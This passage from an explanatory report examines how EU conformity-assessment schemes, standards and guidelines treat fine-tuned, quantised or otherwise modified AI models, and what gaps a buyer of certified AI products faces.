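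### How existing schemes treat modified models

Buyers should first check what kind of thing a certificate covers. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report by two European standards bodies, lists products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people as possible subjects. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers a management system. The software company could keep such a certificate through a hundred fine-tunes, because it shows how the company manages changes, not whether any particular model is safe.

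AESIA's guideline covers modified systems but mostly restates the Act's rules. It lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, but its section on modifications doesn't mention fine-tuning, quantisation or a new base model.

In July, the European Union introduced a new classification for assessors. Notified bodies must use its list of codes to specify which systems they are competent to assess. One code covers all generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies such as AI agents. An assessor with the first code could examine a product built on any of Base A's variants. The codes do not distinguish between an original model and a fine-tune, and they do not permit an assessor to apply results from one to the other.

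In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr recommended that they list examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. He would sort the changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or human oversight, and he classes distillation and fine-tuning on different data as changes to the model. For fine-tuned models, the most useful examples would be routine retraining on similar data, quantisation, and an update to the base model that the product's provider didn't request.
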